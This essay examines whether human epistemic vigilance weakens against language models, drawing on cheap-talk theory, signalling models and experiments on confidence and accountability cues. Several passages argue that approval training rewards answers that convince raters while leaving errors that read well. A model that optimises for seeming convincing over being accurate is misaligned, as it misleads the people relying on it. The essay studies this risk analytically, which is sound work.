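# Reputation and Accountability Cues in Human Judgment of Machine Arguments

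## Epistemic vigilance and the claim about machine arguers

Epistemic vigilance is the checking people do, mostly without noticing, on what others tell them, in case it is mistaken or meant to deceive. The idea comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a survey article that draws on philosophy, linguistics, psychology and the social sciences. Its central claim is that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for this checking, some for assessing the speaker and others for assessing what the speaker says.

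Several writers have applied the idea of epistemic vigilance to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People decide whom to believe partly by asking what a speaker stands to lose by being wrong or dishonest. A machine arguer is a language model that gives a human reader reasons for a conclusion. It can produce a fluent case on almost any subject and seems to lose nothing if the case is bad. These writers have inferred that human defences are weaker against a machine arguer than against a human persuader. Whether they are right depends on how those defences work.

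### Why people check what they hear

If competence were the only issue, blind trust would be a decent policy. Other people are wrong about as often as the listener is, and they know things she doesn't. The trouble, according to Sperber and colleagues, comes from their interests. A listener wants information that is true and relevant. A speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and the message that produces it best may be true or false. The two aims coincide when a parent teaches a child, or when two people coordinate on a joint task, but people talk in many other situations, often with someone whose interests differ from their own. (Speakers don't always have a reason to lie, of course. Where the truth would serve them equally well, it is usually the easier thing to tell.)

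Sperber and colleagues infer from this that vigilance must have evolved together with communication. If listeners had no way to sort good information from bad, listening would stop benefiting them. People still communicate constantly, so the sorting must work well enough to benefit both speakers and listeners on average. This argument from function doesn't show which mechanisms do the sorting, and Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that they regard several of their assumptions as "rather speculative".

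According to a rival view, people believe first and check afterwards, if at all. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested this in the early 1990s with participants who were told they would learn some words of Hopi. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE, and the experimenters sometimes distracted them while the signal was on. Distracted participants later tended to remember false sentences as true, which is what automatic acceptance predicts. Sperber and colleagues reply that it made no difference to participants what a monishna was, so they had no reason to spend effort on it. They point out that the automatic acceptance disappeared in a 2005 experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which had a similar design but used statements that would be informative if false, like "Patrick is a good father".

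Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another enough to pass at close quarters, but each also watches where the others are heading and steers around the occasional absent-minded or aggressive one. This monitoring is usually too slight to spoil the walk, and it increases when something looks wrong. People can trust each other in the street largely because everyone is watching. Sperber and colleagues therefore think vigilance in conversation is compatible with a great deal of trust, but not with blind trust.

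### The speaker and the claim

Source vigilance is the part of this checking that concerns the speaker. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it with this particular audience. Sperber and colleagues count indifference as a lack of benevolence, so a speaker who doesn't care whether her statements are true is unreliable even if she wishes nobody harm. Competence and benevolence also vary with the circumstances. In their example, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

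Working all this out for each speaker, topic and occasion takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. In a 2006 study that the article describes, Willis and Todorov showed participants photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and asked how trustworthy each person was. The answers correlated at 0.73 with judgments made with no time limit. This agreement doesn't make the judgments accurate, and demeanour is a poor guide to lying. Even trained people have trouble spotting liars from their behaviour, including three-year-olds. A listener does better with what she knows about the speaker's motives and past record, which reputation and accountability cues can help her judge. Reputation is a group's shared opinion of a speaker's reliability, which affects how its members treat her. Accountability cues are anything that tells a listener that people can identify the speaker later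 and penalise her for a false claim.

Content vigilance concerns the claim itself. Listeners can accept a logical proof or reject a contradiction no matter who states it. For most claims, though, the listener has to compare the new information with what she already believes. She can't search her whole memory, so she uses the few beliefs she needed to understand the sentence. Suppose she thinks Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells her that he is only 22. Medical training takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. Which of these the listener concludes depends partly on how much she trusts Lucy. Checking the content reveals the conflict but can't always resolve it without some judgment of the source.

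A speaker who can't get a claim accepted on trust can still offer reasons for it. *Why do humans reason* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to judge the arguments others offer. On this argumentative theory, people can be expected to look only for evidence on their own side, because reasoning is a tool for persuasion, and this habit does little damage as long as someone with a different view is checking.

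The only machine discussed in the 2010 article is Google's search engine. Sperber and colleagues observed that people rely on its rankings while knowing almost nothing about how Google produces them. They thought this fairly reasonable, since people had adopted the tool because it worked and presumably still read the pages it found critically. But while a search engine points to documents that other people wrote, a language model composes both the claim and the reasons for it, and its developers have adjusted how it does so.

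### Approval training

Approval training means adjusting a language model so that its answers score higher with human raters, or with a model that predicts their ratings. Before this adjustment, a language model has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, but it converses poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model that completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then ran on into unrelated scraps like those found on web pages. Developers first train the model on sample exchanges until it answers questions. Next they collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask raters which is better. They use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard version, described in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning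 from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means that raters would choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to Lambert, much of what it changes is style, and it is largely responsible for the warm and engaging manner that people now expect from a chatbot.

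### The argument in six premises

The case against trusting human defences here runs as follows.

1. Human speakers stay mostly honest because getting caught costs them.
2. Listeners judge sources partly by cues to that cost.
3. A language model's output does not carry the cost.
4. Approval training rewards what convinces at the moment of reading.
5. The absence of the cues does not itself make listeners suspicious.
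6. Checking the content does not make up the loss.

Therefore vigilance is weaker against an optimized machine arguer than against a human persuader.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to replace her boiler with a heat pump. Her neighbour, who installs them, says she should. Because he would profit from the sale, she discounts his advice a little. But he lives next door and would hear her complaints every winter if the heat pump didn't work, which counts in his favour. Then she asks a chatbot, which returns five well-organized paragraphs in favour of the heat pump. The chatbot has no sales commission to gain and won't have to face her complaints. If the lack of anything at stake puts her on her guard, premise 5 is false of her. If she can check the figures against her own heating bills and would spot a bad one, premise 6 is false of her. Otherwise she can only judge by how good the paragraphs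 sound, and developers have trained the model on very similar judgments.

The argument therefore depends heavily on premises 5 and 6. Someone could accept its claims about human honesty and the machine's lack of stakes, and still reject the conclusion on the grounds that listeners distrust a source with nothing to lose. Sperber and colleagues give some support to premise 5 when they write that understanding an utterance leads to acceptance only if vigilance finds no reason to doubt it, since a source that supplies no such reason would then be believed. Their account gives less support to premise 6. If a proof is as good from a liar as from anyone else, then a machine's reasons might also be judged on their merits, at least by a reader who can follow them.

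Premise 4 justifies the word "optimized" in the conclusion. A machine that faced no consequences for its errors but had not been trained to please would make both convincing and unconvincing mistakes, and readers would catch many of the unconvincing ones. Training on approval tends to remove the mistakes that raters notice and leave those that read well. However, the premise describes only part of how developers make a current model. Lambert treats approval training as one component of a longer process, which now also includes training on problems whose answers a computer can check, where a persuasive wrong answer receives no reward.

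The conclusion is also a comparison between machines and humans, so it could be true even if people resisted both rather well. Some human persuaders are harder to find than the neighbour, and someone who writes an anonymous pamphlet risks little. The contrast is therefore strongest when the listener can identify the human speaker and expects to meet them again.

"Weaker" can mean two things here, which *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) distinguishes using two terms from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a listener tells true claims from false ones, and the criterion is how readily she accepts claims in general. In an invented example, a reader meets 50 true and 50 false claims from human speakers, and accepts 40 of the true and 10 of the false. If she accepts 46 of the true and 20 of the false with a machine, her sensitivity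 has hardly changed, but she has become easier to convince. If she instead accepts 35 of the true and 15 of the false, she still accepts 50 claims in total, but she is worse at choosing which. She accepts more falsehoods in both cases. An experiment that records only how often people agree would miss the second change because the total stays at 50. It would detect the first as a rise from 50 to 66, but couldn't show whether she had become easier to convince or the machine had better arguments.

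Different writers have supplied different parts of the argument. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a blog essay from November 2025, TsviBT comes close to premises 2 and 3, arguing that people who assert something stake a reputation that others keep track of, while nobody stakes one on a model's text. The essay concludes that people shouldn't share such text as if someone had written it, but it doesn't predict how gullible readers will be. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also denies that a language model "bears stakes". In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (January 2026), Maynard adds a psychological mechanism. He holds that features such as fluency and helpfulness are real in a model but lack the information they carry in a person (he calls them "honest non-signals"), and that readers may become less vigilant when they meet them. *Intellectual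 Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) similarly suggests that machine text may fail to trigger readers' checks on the source, and may pass their checks on content by imitating scientific prose.

Kubsch's version, from June 2026, comes closest to the full argument. He claims that training for what readers prefer breaks the link between a confident manner and the penalty a human speaker faces for misplaced confidence. But he would not accept premise 6 as it stands. He thinks readers should judge a machine's output by its content, and that they can if they have enough background knowledge and the habit of using it. He worries about readers who half-notice that something doesn't fit but accept the output because it sounds confident.

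Maynard and Kubsch are both answering Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 article and argued in 2020 that people are hard to deceive and that attempts at mass persuasion usually fail. Neither disputes this about human persuaders. They disagree with him about whether the same defences work against machines, and so far the disagreement is mostly theoretical. Maynard calls his version a hypothesis and writes that direct tests of it "remain to be conducted". Kubsch likewise describes vigilance as untested where it would matter most, when readers face confident but wrong claims from a machine.

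## Why the risk of being caught keeps human speakers mostly honest

The first premise of the argument is that human speakers stay mostly honest because being caught in a lie hurts them. Talking takes almost no effort, whether what is said is true or false. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. If the speaker wants something from the listener, it isn't obvious why the listener should take the speaker's words seriously.

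When a lie is as easy to tell as the truth, fear of getting caught may be what makes speakers worth listening to. But speakers have little need to lie when they want what the listener wants, so premise 1 also depends on how honest shared interests would keep speakers if there were no penalty for lying.

### Cheap talk without penalties

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the standard analysis, models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, then the receiver takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither party can do better by changing only their own strategy, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth falls in.

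Suppose for now that the neighbour who installs heat pumps will never see his customer again. Her house needs a pump of between 5 and 15 kilowatts. Every size is equally likely, and only he can work out which is right. She wants the correct size, while he would like to sell her 1 kilowatt more than she needs. If she believed whatever exact figure he gave, he would add 1 kilowatt to the true one. If she learned to subtract 1, he would add 2, and so on, so she can't trust exact figures.

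But he can truthfully tell her whether she needs a small pump or a large one, provided that "small" means below 8 kilowatts. When she hears "small" she buys a 6.5-kilowatt pump, the average of that range, and when she hears "large" she buys an 11.5-kilowatt one. If she needs 8 kilowatts, he would like to sell her 9, which is halfway between the two, so he has no reason to prefer either word. He does better by saying "small" when she needs less than 8 and "large" when she needs more, and both answers are true. If he wanted to oversell by only half a kilowatt, three grades would work instead of two. If he wanted to oversell by 2.5 kilowatts or more, she would learn nothing useful by asking him. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar.

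Nobody in this example punishes anyone, so some human honesty needs no penalty. But such honesty conveys only coarse information, and none once the speaker's and listener's interests are far enough apart. Premise 1 has to explain why people so often give exact and truthful answers to listeners whose interests conflict with their own.

### Why honest speech can be free

Biologists faced a similar problem in explaining why animal signals are reliable. In the 1970s Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that these signals are reliable because they are wasteful. A peacock's tail takes a lot of energy to grow and carry, and a weak male can't sustain a big one, so a peahen can treat a big tail as evidence of a good mate. The principle doesn't seem to explain why human speakers are honest, because speech wastes almost no energy.

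Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, argued that the handicap principle puts the cost in the wrong place. What keeps signals honest is the cost of sending a false one, and the honest signal can be free. In their simplest illustration, an animal of quality q sends a signal s that claims some level of quality, and pays a cost D:

D(q, s) = 0 if s ≤ q, and D(q, s) = ∞ if s > q.

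If an animal can claim anything up to its true quality without penalty but dies if it claims more, every animal will signal its true quality and none will be penalized. Lachmann and colleagues went on to prove that smooth and much milder penalties can have nearly the same effect, as long as the penalty rises sharply around the honest signal.

The classic example in nature, though a contested one, is the male sparrow's black bib. A bigger bib indicates a better fighter and takes very few resources to grow. But other sparrows can test the signal by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs are too big for their fighting ability. A peahen can't test a male's genetic quality this way, because it shows only later, in her offspring. Lachmann and colleagues predict from this that signals will place little burden on the signaller where interests coincide or where the receiver can verify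 the claim, and a heavy burden elsewhere.

On their account, most human speech works like the sparrow's bib. They imagine a used-car dealer whose car does 20 miles to the gallon. If he tells a buyer it does 30 and she finds out, she may sue him, hit him or ruin his name. If he tells her it does 10, that is just as false, but she is unlikely to mind. So the penalty rises steeply in the direction where lying would benefit the speaker, which is roughly the shape the mathematics requires.

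It also helps that listeners can attach the penalty to a whole sentence rather than to individual words. Suppose each word carried a fixed penalty, and a man could ask his kinsman for one, two or three goats, rabbits or apples. The penalty for saying "two" would have to be large enough to stop a man who needs one goat from asking for two. With a penalty that large, nobody would ever ask for two apples.

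Lachmann and colleagues expect cheap talk to break down when people meet only once, when nobody can check the claim, or when the gain from lying outweighs the punishment. They describe their account of language as a sketch. A full version would have to explain why anyone would punish a liar, since doing so takes time and can be dangerous.

### The repeated-dealing formula

How large a lie the threat of punishment can deter is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a speaker and a listener deal with each other again and again, and use four quantities:

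- b is what the speaker gains in each period from the listener's trust.
- g is the extra gain that a lie would bring him now.
- p is the chance that the listener finds out, after which she never believes him again.
- δ is the weight, from 0 up to but not including 1, that he gives to the next period compared with this one. It is low if he is impatient or doubts that they will meet again.

A speaker who gets caught loses b in every later period. He values the first of these losses at bδ today, the next at bδ², and so on, and the whole series adds up to bδ/(1 − δ). Since he suffers it only with probability p, lying doesn't pay when

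g ≤ p · b · δ/(1 − δ).

With b = 1 and δ = 0.9, the listener's future trust is worth 9 to the speaker. If p is 0.3, the threat of being caught deters lies worth up to 2.7. If p is 0.1, it deters only those worth up to 0.9. In a single encounter, δ is 0, which makes the right-hand side 0, so the threat deters no profitable lie, however likely detection is. The same condition rules out lying every time, because if one lie isn't worth the risk, neither is a string of them. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of animal signalling, in which low-cost signals can evolve despite conflicting interests if the same individuals interact repeatedly.

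The formula also covers carelessness, since g can stand for the effort a speaker saves by not checking a claim. A speaker who expects to answer for his mistakes has a reason to check first.

The formula assumes that nobody knows which meeting will be the last. If both parties knew, the speaker would have nothing to lose by lying at the final meeting. The listener would expect this and distrust him then anyway, so the speaker would also have nothing to lose by lying at the meeting before it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier meeting. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a little doubt about a player's motives can make reputation worth having even in games with a known end.

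Doubt about motives also gives dishonest people a reason to behave well for a while. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The second person benefits from building credibility with accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. With the numbers above and p at 0.3, a speaker might keep a perfect record for years by passing up every lie worth less than 2.7, then lie when an unexpected chance to gain 5 comes along. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how governments manage sources of secret intelligence, write that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in models of this kind. A good record is therefore least reassuring when the speaker has unusually much to gain.

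### Gossip

In the formula so far, only the deceived listener withdraws her trust. Gossip can lead people who were never deceived to withdraw theirs too. Suppose nine other households also rely on the heat-pump installer, and each household's trust is worth 1 per period to him. If p is 0.1 and his victim keeps quiet, he expects to lose 0.9 by lying to her. If she tells the other nine and they believe her, he expects to lose 9, so the threat deters lies that would gain him ten times as much. Gossip may also raise p, because a neighbour who hears what he said may know something the customer didn't. It can even protect a one-time customer, if she talks to people who might hire him later. Lachmann and colleagues point out that language makes such enforcement easier, since it lets people share what they know about one another's reliability.

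Gossip can also be wrong. Sperber and colleagues think reputations reflect behaviour best in small groups, where many people know the person directly and can compare opinions. In a large population, most people pass on reputations they cannot assess, and accept them only because everyone else does.

False accusations weaken the deterrent. Let f be the chance that gossips label the speaker a liar in a period when he told the truth. The largest lie that the threat deters is then (p − f) · b · δ/(1 − δ(1 − f)). With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, this limit falls from 2.7 to about 0.95, because lying adds less to his risk and a good name is worth less when he is likely to lose it anyway. The same can happen among sparrows. Lachmann and colleagues note that if birds often misread one another's bibs, even honest ones get into damaging fights.

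### Who keeps speakers honest

The formula doesn't specify how listeners catch liars, and theorists disagree about how much listeners' vigilance contributes to honesty. Sperber and colleagues hold that most communication is honest at least partly because vigilant audiences give speakers fewer opportunities to benefit from lying. In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian replies that vigilance makes only a minor contribution and that speakers are honest mostly for their own reasons.

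His main evidence is that people are bad at detecting lies as they hear them. Average accuracy across studies is about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. If half of the statements are lies, a listener with that score disbelieves lies only 8 percentage points more often than truths. Even with no false accusations, a p of 0.08 in the example above would deter only lies worth up to 0.72. People do badly partly because they look for the wrong signs. In a survey across 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Yet of 46 studies on this, only five found that liars avert their gaze more than truth-tellers, six found the opposite, and 35 found no relationship.

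Michaelian adopts an explanation from the communication researcher Timothy Levine, who thinks most people lie without giving anything away, while a few are so transparent that almost everyone catches them. Levine compares this to a true-false exam with 90 questions too hard for any student and ten that every student can answer. Everyone would score about 55, whatever their ability. This would explain why neither training nor police experience makes people much better at detecting lies. Michaelian concludes that listeners accept what they hear by default and check it deliberately only when something odd prompts them, such as a speaker's sudden nervousness.

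Most of these experiments use videotaped strangers, but according to Michaelian, studies of close relationships haven't found that people are better at detecting lies told by those they know.

If listeners are so poor at spotting lies, communication can survive only when lies are rare. Surveys suggest that they are, with most people lying infrequently and a few lying a lot, although Michaelian admits that this evidence is limited. He gives three reasons why most people seldom lie. The social reason is that liars risk losing their reputation and future dealings. The emotional reason is that lying breaks a norm most people have internalised. The cognitive reason, which he considers the most important, is that lying takes extra mental work. Liars have to make up a coherent story, hold back the truth, and watch both their own behaviour and the listener's reactions. In experiments by the psychologist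 Aldert Vrij and his colleagues, lies became easier to detect when the researchers gave liars an additional mental burden, which suggests that lying already took effort.

Emotional and cognitive costs apply whether or not anyone finds out. If they add up to c, the condition for honesty becomes

g ≤ c + p · b · δ/(1 − δ).

Premise 1 mentions only the second term, so it is incomplete if Michaelian is right. But mental effort seems too weak a deterrent to explain honesty when a lot of money is at stake. A dealer who could make £2,000 from a false mileage figure won't be put off by the effort of keeping up the story. For lies of that size, the chance of discovery and the value of future trust must matter more, unless his conscience is unusually strong.

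Michaelian accepts that people often uncover a lie later, through physical evidence or from a third party, and that the prospect of punishment if that happens helps keep speakers honest. But he uses "vigilance" to mean detecting deception in real time, so he doesn't count later discovery. Sperber and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include attention to a speaker's past record and reputation. So the disagreement is partly about what "vigilance" means, and the two sides are fairly close on the point that premise 1 needs, that liars risk being punished later.

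They also draw different lessons from experiments with children. In one, researchers told children that a puppet was a "big liar". Children of four and older inferred the opposite of what the puppet told them, while three-year-olds tended to believe it. Michaelian objects that the researchers had already told the children whom to distrust, so the experiment can't show that children can detect a liar for themselves. He is right, but deterrence doesn't require that ability. A bad reputation hurts a liar as long as people who hear of it act on it, as the older children did.

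In his reply, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), Sperber argues that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. If so, the rarity of lying isn't evidence against vigilance, much as a low burglary rate doesn't show that locks are useless. Both accounts predict that people who deal with each other regularly will mostly tell the truth, but their predictions differ when the speaker has less to lose.

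### If the speaker's costs vanish

When a person can speak anonymously and will never face the listener again, the second term of the condition drops to zero, but c remains because he still has a conscience and lying still takes effort. Michaelian's account implies that he will lie more but will still often choose not to, especially when he has little to gain. If honesty results mainly from vigilance, as Sperber argues, it should decline further wherever the speaker's interests conflict with the listener's.

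The two accounts also differ about the listener. Sperber and colleagues think vigilance rises when the situation calls for it, so a listener who realises that the speaker has nothing to lose should trust him less and examine his claims more closely, though experiments are needed to show how well listeners read such cues. On Michaelian's account, she believes the speaker by default until his behaviour strikes her as odd, and a speaker who can't be held accountable needn't behave oddly. Michaelian suggests that this habit may have suited small ancestral groups, where people could find out about lies afterwards, but may serve people less well now that they deal with many strangers only once.

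If c also vanishes, the speaker feels no guilt and can produce a false statement as easily as a true one. A language model might be such a speaker, depending on what it or its developer stands to lose. On Michaelian's account, nothing about the speaker would then keep falsehoods rare, and listeners are poor at filtering them out. On Sperber's account, listeners' vigilance would also no longer keep the speaker honest, but they could still compare what they hear with what they know and stop listening to a source that kept proving unreliable.

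Neither account implies that a speaker who faces no penalty for lying will lie, since he also needs something to gain from it. The installer who wants exactly what his customer wants will tell her the right size even if he can't be punished. But if checking the size takes any effort, he has a reason to guess.

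## The cues listeners use to judge whether a speaker can be held to account

In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, Hugo Mercier writes that one thing people want to know about a speaker is "Can I hold her accountable if she proves mistaken?" Premise 2 of the argument is that listeners judge speakers partly by cues to the answer. They have to rely on cues because any penalty for a false claim would come later, if at all.

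A listener can use five cues to judge whether a speaker can be held to account: how accurate he has been before, what he gains if she believes him, how strongly he commits himself to the claim, whether anyone could trace it back to him, and whether the two will meet again. These cues match the formula for honesty fairly well. The speaker's interests determine what he would gain from a lie, a traceable claim raises his chance of getting caught, and a good record and future dealings are what he would lose. Commitment, the degree to which a speaker takes responsibility for a claim and so accepts blame if it is false, makes the penalty larger.

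### Past accuracy and visible interests

Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on alarm calls from an animal that has raised several false alarms, although Sperber and colleagues suspect that the monkeys simply come to treat its calls as noise. Human infants notice at 16 months when someone misuses a familiar word, and three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right in the past.

*The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies with children aged three to five. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred the word of a benevolent speaker to that of a malevolent one. In the second, an understanding of lies again appeared only at four. In the third, the ability to recognise a lie from someone who meant to deceive them appeared at around four and kept improving for another two years. Mascaro and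 Sperber conclude that these are separate abilities. A three-year-old who avoids a malevolent speaker may not know what a lie is or that a liar could face consequences, so her preference is evidence of source vigilance but little evidence for premise 2.

Adults hold a bad record against a speaker. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,656 participants. Participants trusted a source less after it shared a false news story, even when the story suited their politics, and the lost trust was hard to regain. One false story among true ones lowered trust more than one true story among false ones raised it, so a source with a good record has a lot to lose from a single falsehood.

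A speaker can care about their reputation without caring about accuracy. Asako, Kamijo and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback*, modelled people who decide whether to share news and then receive likes or negative comments. In the model, people with unreliable sources learn from this feedback to stop sharing, but fake news spreads more when people share for the sake of their reputation than when they care about accuracy.

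A track record is also of little use to listeners who never find out whether the speaker was right. They can only compare what he says with what they already think. This works reasonably well if his mistakes are independent of theirs, but if he shares one of their misconceptions, he will seem reliable whenever he repeats it.

A speaker's interests can count for or against his credibility. A heat-pump installer who earns a commission has a reason to exaggerate, but if he promises to pay the difference when a customer's bills exceed his estimate, he has a reason to get the estimate right. Professional advisers often have a reason to exaggerate too. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) points out that many of them earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. A listener can take a speaker's interests into account only if she knows about them.

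### Confidence as something to lose

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that a speaker who sounds sure accepts a bigger loss if he turns out to be wrong. Saying "I'm sure" is no harder than saying "I think so", so if speakers risked nothing by sounding sure, everyone would sound as sure as possible and listeners would learn to ignore confidence.

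Four experiments tested how an adviser's confidence affects trust when the advice turns out to be bad. In the first three, participants received the same advice from two people, one confident and one hesitant, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When they learned that the advice was bad, they trusted the hesitant adviser more. The third and fourth experiments also included a choice between two advisers who differed in competence. Participants followed the more competent adviser, but when the advice failed, the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one. Since people had followed both and both were wrong, the extra loss seems to come from the confidence itself.

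Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, repeated the basic design with 37 online participants. Each read a story set at work in which two colleagues made the same claim with different degrees of confidence. In one story, a projector is missing from a conference room. One colleague is sure that Louis took it to the central office, while the other thinks so but isn't certain. After the claim proved false, participants had to choose one colleague to give a demeaning project and one to ask for a kindergarten recommendation. Twenty-seven participants (73%) gave the project to the confident colleague, and 31 (84%) asked the hesitant one for the recommendation. Because the choices were forced, the figures don't show how many participants would have punished anyone if they could have chosen neither colleague.

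Confident witnesses can also lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with students. In the second, which The Psychologist summarises, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the unconfident witness more credible.

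A follow-up by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) again used two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom participants believed depended on whether a witness had been justified in believing what he said, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their judgments. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, illustrate this with a witness who confidently identifies a passenger and is wrong only because the passenger has an identical twin. Another witness names the right person, but security footage shows that he could not have seen the person's face. In their two experiments, strong evidence restored trust in confident speakers who were wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in confident speakers who were right.

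Tenney and her colleagues think these results arise because listeners assume that a speaker's confidence tracks his accuracy, and drop the assumption when they see that it doesn't. A listener could do this without blaming the speaker. Vullioud and colleagues think that listeners hold the speaker responsible. Premise 2 needs something like this second explanation, because it says that listeners respond to what the speaker has at stake. Most of the results fit both explanations. The demeaning project favours the second, because a listener who merely doubted the speaker's accuracy would have no reason to punish him. The leniency towards the witness fooled by a twin perhaps favours it too, because the witness had done nothing careless.

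A confident speaker loses nothing until somebody discovers his mistake. Sah and colleagues tested how much that discovery matters. In their first study, 184 people, nearly all students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. Some were right about the first five photographs and others were wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each of the five. Participants rated the credibility of wrong advisers at 2.23 on average if they were confident and 2.84 if they were hesitant. Among the right advisers, confidence raised the rating from 3.67 to 4.00. The adviser's accuracy reliably changed how far participants shifted their own estimates towards the adviser's, but misplaced confidence didn't, even though it lowered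 credibility ratings.

The second study varied whether its 377 participants could find out if the adviser had been right. Those who couldn't find out moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference. Other participants could buy the information for one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one.

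A listener who assumes a speaker wouldn't sound so sure if he might be wrong has less reason to check his claim. If she doesn't check, he risks very little by sounding confident, which is a problem for the idea that confidence works as a stake. Speakers seem to exploit this. According to *Trust is a two-way street*, a 2025 paper on advice-taking, confident advisers are persuasive even though confidence has little or no relation to accuracy, and even when they inflate it to gain influence.

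### What a listener can pin on a speaker

To penalise a speaker, people have to know who made the claim and exactly what he claimed. A speaker who only hints can deny having made the claim. Mazzarella and colleagues tested this with a story about a missing projector. Adam states that Louis removed it. Joe says only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office the day before, which leads the listener to the same conclusion. In fact, someone had misplaced the projector, and Louis had used a different one. Of 41 participants, 30 (73%) preferred to ask Joe rather than Adam about kindergartens, as did 35 of 50 (70%) in a repeat of the experiment. Hinting protected Joe's reputation more clearly than it protected him from punishment. In the first experiment, 26 of the 41 participants gave a demeaning project to Adam rather than Joe, too few to rule out chance, and in the repeat the split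 was exactly even.

Whether a colleague presupposed a falsehood or stated it outright made little difference to how much participants trusted and punished them. For example, "It was Louis who removed the projector" presupposes that somebody removed it.

However, Louis really had given a presentation, so some participants may have preferred Joe because he had said nothing false. The experiment also shows that a speaker who hints is harder to blame partly because many listeners don't get the message. Mazzarella and colleagues kept only participants who agreed that Joe meant the projector had gone. In the two conditions with a hinting speaker, 130 of 210 said no or didn't know.

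In *Commitment and communication*, Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020) argue against the view that hinting lowers commitment, using theoretical arguments and three studies of promises. They also ask whether it matters how much the hearer will rely on the promise. Promises may be a special case, because someone who has arranged her day around a promise has a grievance if it is broken, however vaguely the other person worded it.

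It is even harder to hold speakers to account for their body language. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 online participants to choose a partner for a paid task that involved reading emotions from faces. Half read statements in which one candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round and the other expected to be below average. The other half watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. One spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke boldly, while the other leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly. At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident man. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. After that, 60% of those who had read the statements chose the cautious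 man, but 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one.

Tenney and colleagues' explanation is plausible deniability. A listener can repeat a speaker's words to a third person, but it is hard to describe exactly how he sat and harder to prove what he meant by it. The man in the video had made no claim about his score, so the score couldn't prove him wrong. A confident manner did hurt the person who showed it in the one condition of a later experiment that clearly tied the manner to a checkable claim.

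Of the cues here, the prospect of meeting again has the least direct evidence. Mazzarella and colleagues set all their stories at work, where the listener would go on dealing with both speakers, so the stories can't show how she would treat someone she never expected to see again. Sperber and colleagues think that some people care more than others about long-term benefits, and that these people adopt a policy of being trustworthy and advertise it in their everyday behaviour. Listeners would benefit if they could recognise such people on sight.

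### Why demeanour is a poor substitute

Listeners mostly can't tell from a speaker's demeanour whether the speaker is lying. The average accuracy of 54% that Michaelian cites comes from Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), which combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. People correctly judged 47% of lies deceptive and 61% of truths honest. Since they also believed 53% of the lies, they were poor at telling the two apart. Bond and DePaulo add that the effect isn't trivial, since it is somewhat larger than the typical effect in social psychology. Demeanour must therefore carry a little information.

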